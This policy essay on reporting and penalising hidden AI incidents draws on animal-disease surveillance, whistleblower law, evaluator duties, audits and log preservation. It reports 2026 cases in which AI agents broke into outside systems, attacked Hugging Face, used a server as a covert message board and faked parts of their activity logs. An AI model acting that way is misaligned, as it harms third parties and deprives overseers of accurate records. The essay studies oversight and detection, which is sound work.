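### How health authorities hear from other people

Laboratories in many countries have to report notifiable human infections too, alongside the patient's doctor. Effler and colleagues tested automatic reporting in Hawaii in 1998. Computers at three clinical laboratories sent positive results straight to the health department, while staff kept reporting in the usual ways. The staff reported 156 illnesses. The automatic reports brought the total to 357 and arrived almost four days earlier on average. A laboratory has little reason to hide a result, so the staff had probably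 forgotten to report the other cases or been too busy.

The International Health Regulations apply the same principle to governments. A country that finds an imported case of a disease that could spread internationally has to tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable, so the country where the outbreak began can't count on its neighbours to keep quiet about it. Some countries also take reports from the public. Australia runs a 24-hour telephone line for suspected animal disease, which a neighbour or truck driver can call as easily as the animal's owner.

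People won't use a channel if they expect nothing good from whoever answers. Millar, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *Community engagement strengthens pig disease knowledge and passive surveillance in Timor-Leste*, interviewed pig farmers in a country where African swine fever had killed more than 50,000 pigs in 2019. Farmers seldom told the government's veterinary technicians about sick or dead pigs because they didn't trust the diagnostic system. Most technicians had little experience of taking samples. The project trained and equipped them, and in one district they followed this procedure:

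1. A farmer reports the death of a growing or adult pig with no obvious cause other than disease.
2. A technician visits the farm, using fuel that the project pays for, and records details of the pig and the rest of the herd.
3. The technician examines the carcass and preserves tissue samples.
4. The samples go to the national laboratory in Dili and on to one in Darwin, Australia, which tests them for African swine fever and other diseases.

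The project investigated 27 dead pigs this way, the most its budget allowed, so the figure doesn't show how many farmers would have reported. Technicians also taught farmers in three villages about feed, pens and disease, and farmers said afterwards they were more willing to report. But these farmers had volunteered for the lessons, and nobody published a count of reports from before and after them.

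The technicians came to help the farmer, not to punish anyone. NASA keeps the same separation, more formally, for pilots' reports.

### What employees may report

A developer's own staff are the most likely to know about an incident that the company has hidden, but they have a lot to lose by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

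California's SB 53 gives employees two kinds of protection, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including a missed incident report, a misleading safety statement or a breach of the safety framework that a large developer has to publish. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be a specific and substantial one to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, so the law's very high threshold of harm applies to these reports too. It isn't clear how many of a company's staff count as covered employees.

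Covered employees are protected if they report such a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. They aren't protected if they report it to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. They are protected if they report legal violations to the office, because an older California law covers such reports to any government agency.

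An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, legal fees and an order to stop it. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same without the report. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a "large" developer under the law, so the employee's lawsuit is a much greater deterrent.

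The law doesn't cover contractors. An earlier version of the bill did, but legislators removed that coverage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a serious gap because developers often hire contractors to attack their models in tests. New York's general whistleblower law covers individual contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the danger threatens only one person.

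| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | Outside recipients | Remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and labor code | Employees; only some for dangers that break no law | Legal violations; catastrophic risks | Attorney general and federal authorities; any government agency for violations | Damages, legal fees, court order; fine up to $10,000 | SB 53 in force since January 2026 |
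| New York labor law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Legal violations; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees; penalty up to $10,000 | In force in this form since 2022 |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | People with a work connection, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the Act | AI Office, national authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each member state | AI Office channel since November 2025; directive applies to the Act since August 2026 |
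| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a danger; security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Not passed |

People can report anonymously to the AI Office through an online form and receive replies. But the form is for reporting breaches of the Act, so the Act's exemption for testing could exclude many of the incidents of 2026.

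The federal bill offers the most generous remedies of the four. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee complains to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department does not decide within 180 days. No contract can waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

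Neither route has succeeded so far. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. The Senate had not begun to debate its defense bill by then. If the protections don't pass by early January, when this Congress ends, a sponsor will have to introduce them again.

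### Testing these protections on June's warnings

Suppose an OpenAI employee disagreed on 27 June with the decision to let the cybersecurity test continue, and wanted to tell the government. SB 53 might not have protected them. OpenAI had not missed a reporting deadline, because agents' use of a server as a message board is not a critical safety incident. The employee would have had to argue that the test posed a catastrophic risk or broke the company's published framework. After the attack on Hugging Face, the employee could have reported a suspected violation of hacking laws, but these usually require intent.

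The federal bill would fit the case better. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have never required a catastrophe before a danger counts as "substantial and specific", a phrase long used in the law for government employees. But the bill protects reports about a company's *failure to respond* to such a danger. There was a response to complain about on 27 June, but the team that saw the message board in May might have had nothing to report under this wording, because the company had not yet decided what to do. An early warning could therefore have less protection than a late one. Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

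None of the three American texts protects an employee who warns the victim. If someone at OpenAI had written to the German wiki's moderator in June, the company could have treated the message as a breach of confidentiality. The employee would have had to tell an official instead and hope that the official passed the warning on.

Internal channels might have done more in this case. Large developers in California must let covered employees report anonymously within the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. An employee worried about the message board could have used such a channel to reach leaders who didn't know about it. But the attack came two weeks after the alert, so a monthly update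 would have been too slow. Anonymity is also weak in a small team. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can often guess who wrote a report and that the law doesn't forbid it from trying.

Even when each employee is unlikely to report an incident, the chance that at least one will can be substantial. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden incident and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, which raises the detection probability in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.43. With the draft safe harbor, the penalty needed to deter concealment falls from 147 to 67. These figures assume that the employees decide independently. If they all fear the same manager, the chance of a report may be little higher than 1%.

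### Evaluators in the laboratory's position

Outside evaluators test models for a developer, often before release, and may see an incident while it is happening. They usually sign confidentiality agreements. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had worked under such an agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR added that no other report on its website had needed this approval. The agreement would not necessarily have stopped METR from reporting an incident, but an evaluator with less money for lawyers might not risk reporting one.

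SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation companies. The federal bill would protect a self-employed tester whom the developer pays, but its definition of an employer depends on paying an individual for work. A developer that stopped hiring an evaluation company, or stopped working with an unpaid one, might not be retaliating against anyone the bill covers.

A duty to report would solve more of this problem than a right to report. Confidentiality agreements commonly exempt disclosures the law requires, and a duty also protects the evaluator from accusations of disloyalty. A laboratory that reports a case of tuberculosis hasn't betrayed the doctor who sent the sample, because every laboratory would have done the same.

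The objection is that developers might stop hiring evaluators, as farmers may avoid calling a vet. In the earlier example, reporting an incident under the draft safe harbor costs the developer 80, while hiding it costs 36 on average if there is no concealment penalty. An evaluator's duty to report therefore adds 44 to the developer's cost for each incident that the evaluator finds and the developer would have hidden. If a developer expects a 10% chance of such a finding, the duty adds 4.4 to the expected cost of hiring an evaluator, which the developer could probably accept. At an 80% chance, it adds about 35. This suggests that the duty would mainly discourage the developers that most need an evaluation.

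The best answer is to make some evaluations compulsory. Illinois already requires independent audits. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's draft from that month would have required the largest developers to have two audits a year. The duty to report should also apply to every evaluator, including those that developers hire voluntarily, so that no evaluator can win business by promising to keep quiet.

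An evaluator's duty to report should be narrow, because evaluators are paid to look for model misbehavior and see it routinely. They should have to report only the three events that a developer would always have to report, such as a model entering an outside system.

### Victims, cloud providers and researchers

A victim has the clearest right to speak, since it has usually signed no agreement to keep quiet and is describing its own network. But it may see only part of the incident. Hugging Face could describe an intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the wiki's moderator thought the posts were spam. So a channel for victims needs someone who can examine logs and ask several developers whether the traffic was theirs. The developers should have to answer within a few days.

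Cloud providers rent out the computers many agents run on and can see which outside addresses those computers contact, but usually not why. Contracts and privacy law also limit what they may read. Large providers may have a conflict of interest when reporting on AI developers, because Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. A duty to look for incidents in customers' data would be intrusive and would produce many false alarms. Requiring providers to pass on warnings would be more reasonable. If a victim complains about an attack from a rented computer, or an evaluator has only the address of a victim's rented server, the provider knows which customer to contact.

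Independent researchers are in the weakest position. The volunteers who found agent activity on other websites in September could collect public traces, but they couldn't demand the logs needed to identify the company responsible. They need an office that will take their evidence, ask the developer about it and tell them the result. California's emergency office can ignore what the public sends it, and people who expect no answer are likely to go to a journalist instead.

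### Where the reports should go

A recipient should be independent of the developers, able to keep secrets, skilled enough to understand a report and able to warn others. No existing office or exchange does well on all four:

| Recipient | Independence | Security | Technical skill | Power to warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general or regulator | High, but may punish the company | Some legal confidentiality, though reports can reach other agencies | Has to hire it | Can share with agencies, but has no clear duty to tell victims |
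| California's emergency office | High | The same | Little in AI | The same |
| A neutral body like NASA's | High | Can remove names | Would have to build it | Could send warnings without names |
| Frontier Model Forum | Low, because developers run it | Small, closed group | High | Six member companies |
| SAFE, as drafted | Mixed, with no seat for OpenAI or Anthropic so far | Confidential, but many possible members | High in cybersecurity | Would warn victims and publish advice |

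California's attorney general can act on a violation, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene when a model is dangerous but no law has been broken. It adds that the state's emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Neither office has to guarantee anonymity to an outside whistleblower.

A federal office could serve the whole country. One candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that proposed compulsory CAISI tests would be limited by the agency's staffing and tools. An incident desk would compete for the same staff. A June executive order also directed federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that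 volunteer.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about serious risks. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement was used unclear. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) has since explained that Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information on flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. They may use this information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as better monitoring or testing. The nine do not include telling outsiders that an agent has entered their systems.

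The forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no numbers. Since the exchange is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned the other five about the message board it saw in May. If it did, Anthropic and Meta had a reason to search their own logs two months before they disclosed anything.

The forum also argues that near misses should be shared voluntarily, because broad reporting duties could overwhelm regulators with weak signals and make companies afraid to share. The concern about volume is fair, but the forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and a voluntary exchange gives them no reason to include the near misses that embarrass them most. It is easier to accept the forum's other suggestion, that telling a rival about a problem shouldn't by itself create a duty to report it to the government.

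Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped draft SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report unauthorised access to other people's systems and certain near misses, and keep the evidence, including prompts and records of what the agent did. Honest mistakes would also be reportable: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." This would have covered agents that mistook a real company for part of a test.

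SAFE would also notify affected organisations and look for recurring failures, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported when the alliance behind it published the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises neutral governance, with no single company in control. Governments could only observe. But the draft has no safe harbor, and Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance. Without these two developers, which have the most publicly described incidents, the exchange would receive reports mainly from victims and suppliers. Those reports would still be useful because they would raise the chance of detection.

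A neutral public body would be the best recipient. It could take reports from anyone, warn victims and send developers the technical lessons without names. But an office with no power to punish can't stop a dangerous test, so it would need to pass urgent cases to a regulator with the company's name attached, as NASA does with reports of accidents and crimes. It would also have to forward any compulsory notices it received from developers, or they could use it to avoid the regulator.

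### An agent on a stranger's server

Suppose an evaluator is testing a developer's new agent and sees in the log that it found a password online and used it to enter a server outside the test. The server belongs to a small accounting firm that hasn't noticed the intrusion. The evaluator stops the test, but anyone else who finds the password can still use it.

| Route | Steps before the firm hears | Does anyone have to tell the firm? |
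|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer confirms the break-in, identifies the firm and decides to write | Not under the three state AI laws' reporting sections |
| California's emergency office | An official reads the report, understands it and finds the firm | No |
| Attorney general | Staff decide that a law may have been broken and open an inquiry | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | The developer tells five other companies, and one of them goes beyond the agreed uses | No |
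| SAFE, if adopted | The evaluator or developer, as a member, identifies the firm | Yes, as a condition of membership |
| Direct warning | The evaluator identifies the firm and writes to it | No, and a contract may forbid it |

Telling the developer is the natural first step, and it may be enough. OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly once it recognised the agents as its own, while Australia heard nearly three months after the event. The evaluator in this example can't know how long the firm will wait to be told.

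Sending a report through the emergency office delays it and does little to ensure that the firm hears about it. An official must read the report in time, understand it, find the firm and get through to someone there. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the firm hears in about 41% of cases (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). A regulator may still need the report for other reasons.

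A direct warning is quickest, though the accounting firm might take it for a scam. The evaluator should include details the firm can check in its own records, such as the time of the login, the account used and the address the login came from. It should leave out the password and suggest that the firm call back on a number it looks up itself. If the evaluator can identify only the company that hosts the server, that company can forward the warning.

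The law gives the evaluator limited help. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026, but the House wants to continue it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Act also leaves private contracts in force, so it may not release an evaluator from a promise of confidentiality.

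A simple rule could combine the advantages of these routes. The evaluator would tell the developer immediately and the neutral body the same day. The developer would have 24 hours to warn the accounting firm and send the evaluator proof. If no proof arrived, the evaluator would have to warn the firm itself, and no contract could prevent it from doing so. The firm would hear by Tuesday, and it would hear from the developer first if the developer acted quickly.

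## Penalising concealment and detecting it

A developer deciding whether to warn the accounting firm will also consider the penalty for staying silent and the chance that somebody finds out.

### Punishment for hiding disease

Under Canada's *Health of Animals Act*, anyone who owns or looks after an animal must notify an official vet as soon as they become aware of a reportable disease, or of any fact that indicates one. A farmer commits no offence merely by having infected cattle. The maximum penalty for breaking the Act is a fine of C$250,000 and two years in prison, or C$50,000 and six months if prosecutors use the simpler procedure for lesser cases.

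The minister can also withhold compensation from an owner who broke the Act, without needing a criminal trial. This may cost the owner more than the fine. If officials kill 300 cows worth C$3,000 each (invented figures), the owner could lose C$900,000.

The best-known British prosecution followed the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. In February that year, inspectors found signs of the disease in pigs at an abattoir in Essex. Officials traced it to a farm in Northumberland where Bobby Waugh fed his pigs on waste food. Some of his pigs had lesions more than a week old, so signs of the disease had been visible for at least that long.

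In May 2002 a court convicted Waugh, who denied the charges, of failing to report the disease, feeding pigs untreated waste and causing animals unnecessary suffering. The judge banned him from keeping farm animals for 15 years, imposed a three-month curfew and ordered him to pay £10,000 in costs. That sum is tiny compared with the £1.1 billion the government paid in compensation, but no small farmer could have paid for the epidemic. The ban was probably the harshest part of the sentence.

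Uber is a comparable case from the technology industry. In November 2016, hackers told its security chief, Joe Sullivan, that they had copied company data, which turned out to cover about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for people who report software flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The public learned of the breach a year later, after Uber had changed its chief executive.

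In 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, the hacking itself. He received three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

Neither conviction was for missing a reporting deadline. To prove that Sullivan had concealed a felony, prosecutors had to show that he knew about the crime and took active steps to hide it. They would struggle to bring the same charge over most of the AI incidents of 2026. An AI agent can't commit a felony, and if nobody running the test intended a break-in, there may be no felony to conceal. Obstruction is a more realistic charge against a company under investigation. California's subpoena to OpenAI is part of a broader inquiry into other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents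 involving its AI models*, so hiding one of those incidents would be especially risky.

### What the AI laws charge

California and New York have both set penalties for the failure to report itself. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that doesn't report a critical safety incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to certain misleading statements about safety. In New York, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and National Law Review lists failure to report incidents among the violations.

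Both states apply these penalties only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must also report. A young company with a powerful model and few customers could therefore break the reporting rule without facing these penalties.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, for example by failing to report a serious incident. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

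OpenAI has said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. The table compares the maximum penalties with annual revenue of $20 billion. Its last column uses the earlier invented example, in which a developer with the draft safe harbor loses $80 million if it reports the incident and $120 million if others expose the incident.

| Rule | Maximum for one failure to report | Equivalent in sales | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery exceeds |
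|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | 66.7% |
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | 26 minutes | 66.1% |
| Later violation in New York | $3 million | 79 minutes | 65.0% |
| European Union | $600 million | 11 days | 11.1% |

The American penalties barely affect the decision. Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis, but even $10 million would only have lowered the threshold in the last column to 61.5%. Each violation counts separately, so if a company hid 80 reportable incidents, California could seek $80 million, or about 35 hours of sales. But few or none of OpenAI's "over 80" losses of control seem to meet the law's definition.

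The European figure is a ceiling, and the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate. A maximum of 1% of revenue, or $200 million in this example, would be enough to make reporting less expensive than concealment if the chance of discovery were above 25%. Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage also keeps up with a company's growth. For a developer with almost no revenue, the law would also need a minimum figure, as the European Union's has.

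### Who has to know, and what

A $200 million penalty would be harsh for a company whose engineer misread an alert, so the law has to distinguish between a company that hid an incident and one that failed to recognise it.

Under Canada's livestock rule, knowing a single fact that indicates disease is enough to trigger the duty to report. In California, the duty begins when the developer discovers an incident, but the law doesn't say which employee has to discover it. New York's reasonable-belief standard is easier for a prosecutor to meet than California's.

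A further difficulty is that knowledge in large companies is often spread among many people. Different teams at OpenAI each saw part of the problem before the July attack, and perhaps nobody knew enough to realise there was something to report.

An American banking case shows one way to hold a company responsible when knowledge is spread among its employees. The Bank of New England failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals to the tax authorities, and different employees knew different parts of what had happened. A court convicted the bank on 31 counts and fined it $1.24 million. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the verdict and agreed that a company's knowledge can be the sum of what its employees know. Courts have been more reluctant to add up employees' intentions, since a company hasn't necessarily decided to deceive anyone when several employees each knew something harmless.

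A sensible rule for AI developers may be to set penalties according to what staff knew and did. The staff's combined knowledge would be enough to start the reporting period and to justify a modest penalty for missing the deadline. The large penalty for concealment would require proof that at least one person responsible for reporting knew enough to report and chose not to, or deliberately avoided finding out. The largest penalty would be for lying to the regulator or destroying evidence.

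Under this rule, OpenAI would pay no concealment penalty for the cryptocurrency payment, assuming that nobody at the company knew about it before September. It might pay a penalty for inadequate monitoring, and that penalty also addresses a company's incentive not to look. The outcome in the German wiki case would depend on what the visitors of 21 June understood and whom they told. If they told a manager who decided that the matter was only research, a court would have to decide whether the manager believed that.

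### A penalty that grows with delay

A single fixed penalty gives a company no reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline, so charging for each day of delay seems natural. New York will have a penalty of $1,000 a day for failures in developers' registration filings, but not for late incident reports. California has no daily rate for either. The European Commission must consider how long a violation lasted when it sets a fine.

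A daily charge can backfire if it is the same for companies that confess late and companies that get caught. Suppose the penalty for a hidden incident starts at $150 million and grows by $2 million a day, and the chance of discovery is 30%. A company that reports late could pay either the same daily charge or a reduced one of $0.5 million. Ignoring any safe-harbor protection that it would lose by waiting, its expected costs in millions of dollars are:

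| Days late | Report, full daily charge | Report, reduced daily charge | Keep hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| 30 | 140 | 95 | 99 |
| 100 | 280 | 130 | 141 |

Under the full charge, a company that has hesitated for a month is better off staying silent, and increasingly so each day. The reduced charge makes reporting cost less than silence, and less today than tomorrow. In general, the daily charge for reporting late has to be smaller than the daily charge for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught, which here is $0.6 million.

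The time limit for bringing a case should run from the date when the authorities find out about the incident. If it ran from the date of the incident, a company that hid the incident for long enough would escape any penalty.

### Personal liability

Shareholders bear most of the burden of a fine on a company, while a personal penalty would fall on the managers who hid the incident, even if they had since left. The judge who sentenced Sullivan warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect prison, and security chiefs at other companies presumably remember this.

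Personal liability can also discourage disclosure, because the people most exposed to it are often the ones who know the most. On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that there was no need to stop the test whose agents later attacked Hugging Face. If late reporting were a personal offence, those employees would have had a strong reason to say nothing about their advice after the attack. They would also have needed their own lawyers, who would probably have told them not to write anything down.

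American law makes the problem worse because a person can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, but a company cannot refuse to hand over evidence that might incriminate it. Making more employees criminally liable would therefore let more of them refuse to answer. Prosecutors in the Uber case gave one of the company's lawyers immunity so that he would testify against Sullivan.

Personal liability should therefore apply to very few people. One senior executive could sign the company's regular list of incidents, after asking each team in writing whether it had anything to add. The executive would be liable for knowingly signing a false list, and an employee would be liable for knowingly giving the executive a false answer or destroying logs. (Federal law already allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation.) An employee who misjudged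 an alert, or who passed the information on and heard nothing more, would face no personal penalty.

Staff might still stop telling the executive things. Giving a false answer would be an offence but failing to ask an awkward question would not, so the law would have to specify which questions must be asked. It could also protect employees who correct an earlier answer, including a false one, before an investigator contacts them.

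### Keeping the evidence

In the disease cases, the evidence of a late report was in the animals, but for an AI incident it is mostly in the developer's logs, which the developer can delete. SB 53 requires a company to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents it publishes, but has no general duty to preserve the logs of an agent's actions. The European code asks companies to keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years, which helps only after someone has recognised the incident.

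GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. For an agent, a useful list would include:

- its instructions, chain of thought and use of tools
- the outside addresses it contacted
- the permissions it had
- every alert it caused, with the name of whoever examined the alert and what they decided
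- any change to the monitoring while it was running.

Storing all these logs isn't very expensive for a large developer. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data in the autumn. At an assumed price of $5 per terabyte a month, storing that much would cost $3 million a year, or 0.015% of annual sales of $20 billion. Privacy is a stronger objection, because logs can contain customers' pictures or stolen passwords. The company could encrypt the logs and let investigators open only the parts relevant to an incident.

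Agents also shouldn't be able to alter the logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that agents in OpenAI's July incident faked parts of their activity logs. The company should therefore copy each entry immediately to a system that its agents can't reach.

A regulator can help detect changes to a company's logs without receiving the logs themselves. Each day the company would calculate a hash of its logs, a short code that changes if even one character of them does, and send it to the regulator. An investigator who later obtained the logs could recalculate the hash and compare the two. This would reveal any tampering after the hash was sent, but not an entry that was false from the start.

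### Looking for unreported incidents

Preserved logs are useful only if someone outside the company can read them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. For incident reports, the state still relies more on trust than on checking, because SB 53 doesn't give the emergency office a general power to inspect logs for unreported incidents.

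California may soon change this. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would require independent testing and verification during training as well as after release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom had recently signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The Paypers reports that New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced models and help review companies' safety frameworks.

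The independent review of the Hugging Face attack had limits that an audit should avoid. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which was longer than the one week Fortune had reported but still left out May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the incident. Those terms were reasonable for volunteers who needed the company's permission, but a compulsory audit can cover whatever the regulator chooses.

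Who picks and pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with several hundred polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, but a regulator could copy all three for AI audits.

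An auditor can find unreported incidents without reading every test run. If 1% of a company's runs contain an unreported incident, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If only one run in 1,000 does, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. For rarer incidents, it makes more sense to start with alerts that staff dismissed, runs with monitoring switched off, and connections to unfamiliar addresses. The auditor should still read some runs at random, because otherwise the company will soon learn which runs aren't checked.

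Inspectors can miss violations even when they visit the right place. A government vet inspected Waugh's farm for a licence to feed waste food on 24 January 2001, less than four weeks before the discovery at the abattoir. The pigs may not have been infected yet, but the vet did not uncover the illegal feeding. An inspector who looks only at an AI developer's written procedures could easily miss similar violations.

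Victims can supply evidence that the developer doesn't control. Their reports would be much more useful if victims could tell whose agents had visited them, so GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions. A developer could, for example, send all its agents' traffic through a registered set of internet addresses. The German wiki's moderator could then have looked up the source of the strange posts in June. An agent that escaped by another route would not use a registered address, but the logs might still show the escape.

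A regulator could also set up decoy servers that have no legitimate visitors and record any agent that breaks into one. The regulator would then know about an incident without relying on anyone's report, and could check whether the developer reported it.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Decoys and audits also make it possible to estimate how many incidents remain unknown. Epidemiologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors have failed to report. It compares two lists of the same kind of event from separate sources.

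Suppose a developer lists 60 incidents and outsiders find 12, of which 8, or two thirds, are also on the developer's list. If the developer listed the same share of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ ⅔ = 90. The two lists together contain 64 different incidents (60 + 12 − 8), so about 26 are on neither.

The estimate depends heavily on the small number of matches. With 6 matches instead of 8, the total would be 120, and with 10 it would be 72. Matching is also difficult, because two lists may describe the same event differently. For instance, OpenAI's hospital data and Australian government cases may overlap.

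The more serious problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption can fail in several ways:

| What happens | Effect on the example | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 60 and 12 incidents, 8 matches | 90 |
| The company added 4 of the matches only after outsiders published them | Its own list should be 56, with 4 matches | 168 |
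| Outsiders ignored 4 further incidents because the company had already listed them | The outsiders' list should be 16, with 12 matches | 80 |

The second row resembles what happened in 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them. Counting those incidents as matches makes a company's reporting look more complete than it was. Large, conspicuous incidents have the same effect even if the company and the researchers don't copy each other, because both are more likely to notice them.

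OpenAI's own figures are no use for this because both sets come from the same company. If the 27 losses of control it has published are all among the 80 or so it admitted to California, the calculation gives 80 × 27 ÷ 27 = 80, which would mean that no incidents are missing.

Random audits largely solve this problem. If an auditor chooses runs at random, an incident's chance of being in the sample doesn't depend on how noticeable it was or whether the company listed it. The auditor could still miss incidents that left no trace in the logs. Neither method can show whether the company knew about the 26 missing incidents, so a high estimate justifies an investigation but not a concealment penalty.

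Some incidents do not appear in any company's records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might have no record of it, leaving only victims and outside researchers to report it.

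### What few or no reports would mean

California has not yet published any figures on incident reports. The emergency office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's page for tracking it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* (California Agency Reports), lists no earlier summary. The summary will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed.

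California's count of reported incidents could well be zero. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The count may therefore omit the best-known AI incident of the year, although GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the European authorities about it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, as Mission Local reports.

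A year with no reports would be very weak evidence about whether companies are honest. Suppose so few events qualify for reporting that an honest industry has a 95% chance of sending no reports in a year, while a dishonest industry never sends any. Someone who thought honesty and dishonesty equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance of honesty only from 50% to 49% after a year with no reports.

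Now suppose the state widens the definition, so that an honest industry has only a 5% chance of having nothing to report. If the industry then reported nothing, the probability that it was honest would fall from 50% to about 5%. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's September order asked officials how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". His November recommendations also propose wider reporting. Such a change would produce more reports and make the absence of reports much stronger evidence of concealment.

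A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from more incidents, better monitoring or greater willingness to report. The state should therefore publish the number of incidents together with the share of their activity that developers monitor. The executive's signed list would help even when it is empty, because a signed statement that there were no incidents is either true or false, whereas a missing report can be an oversight.

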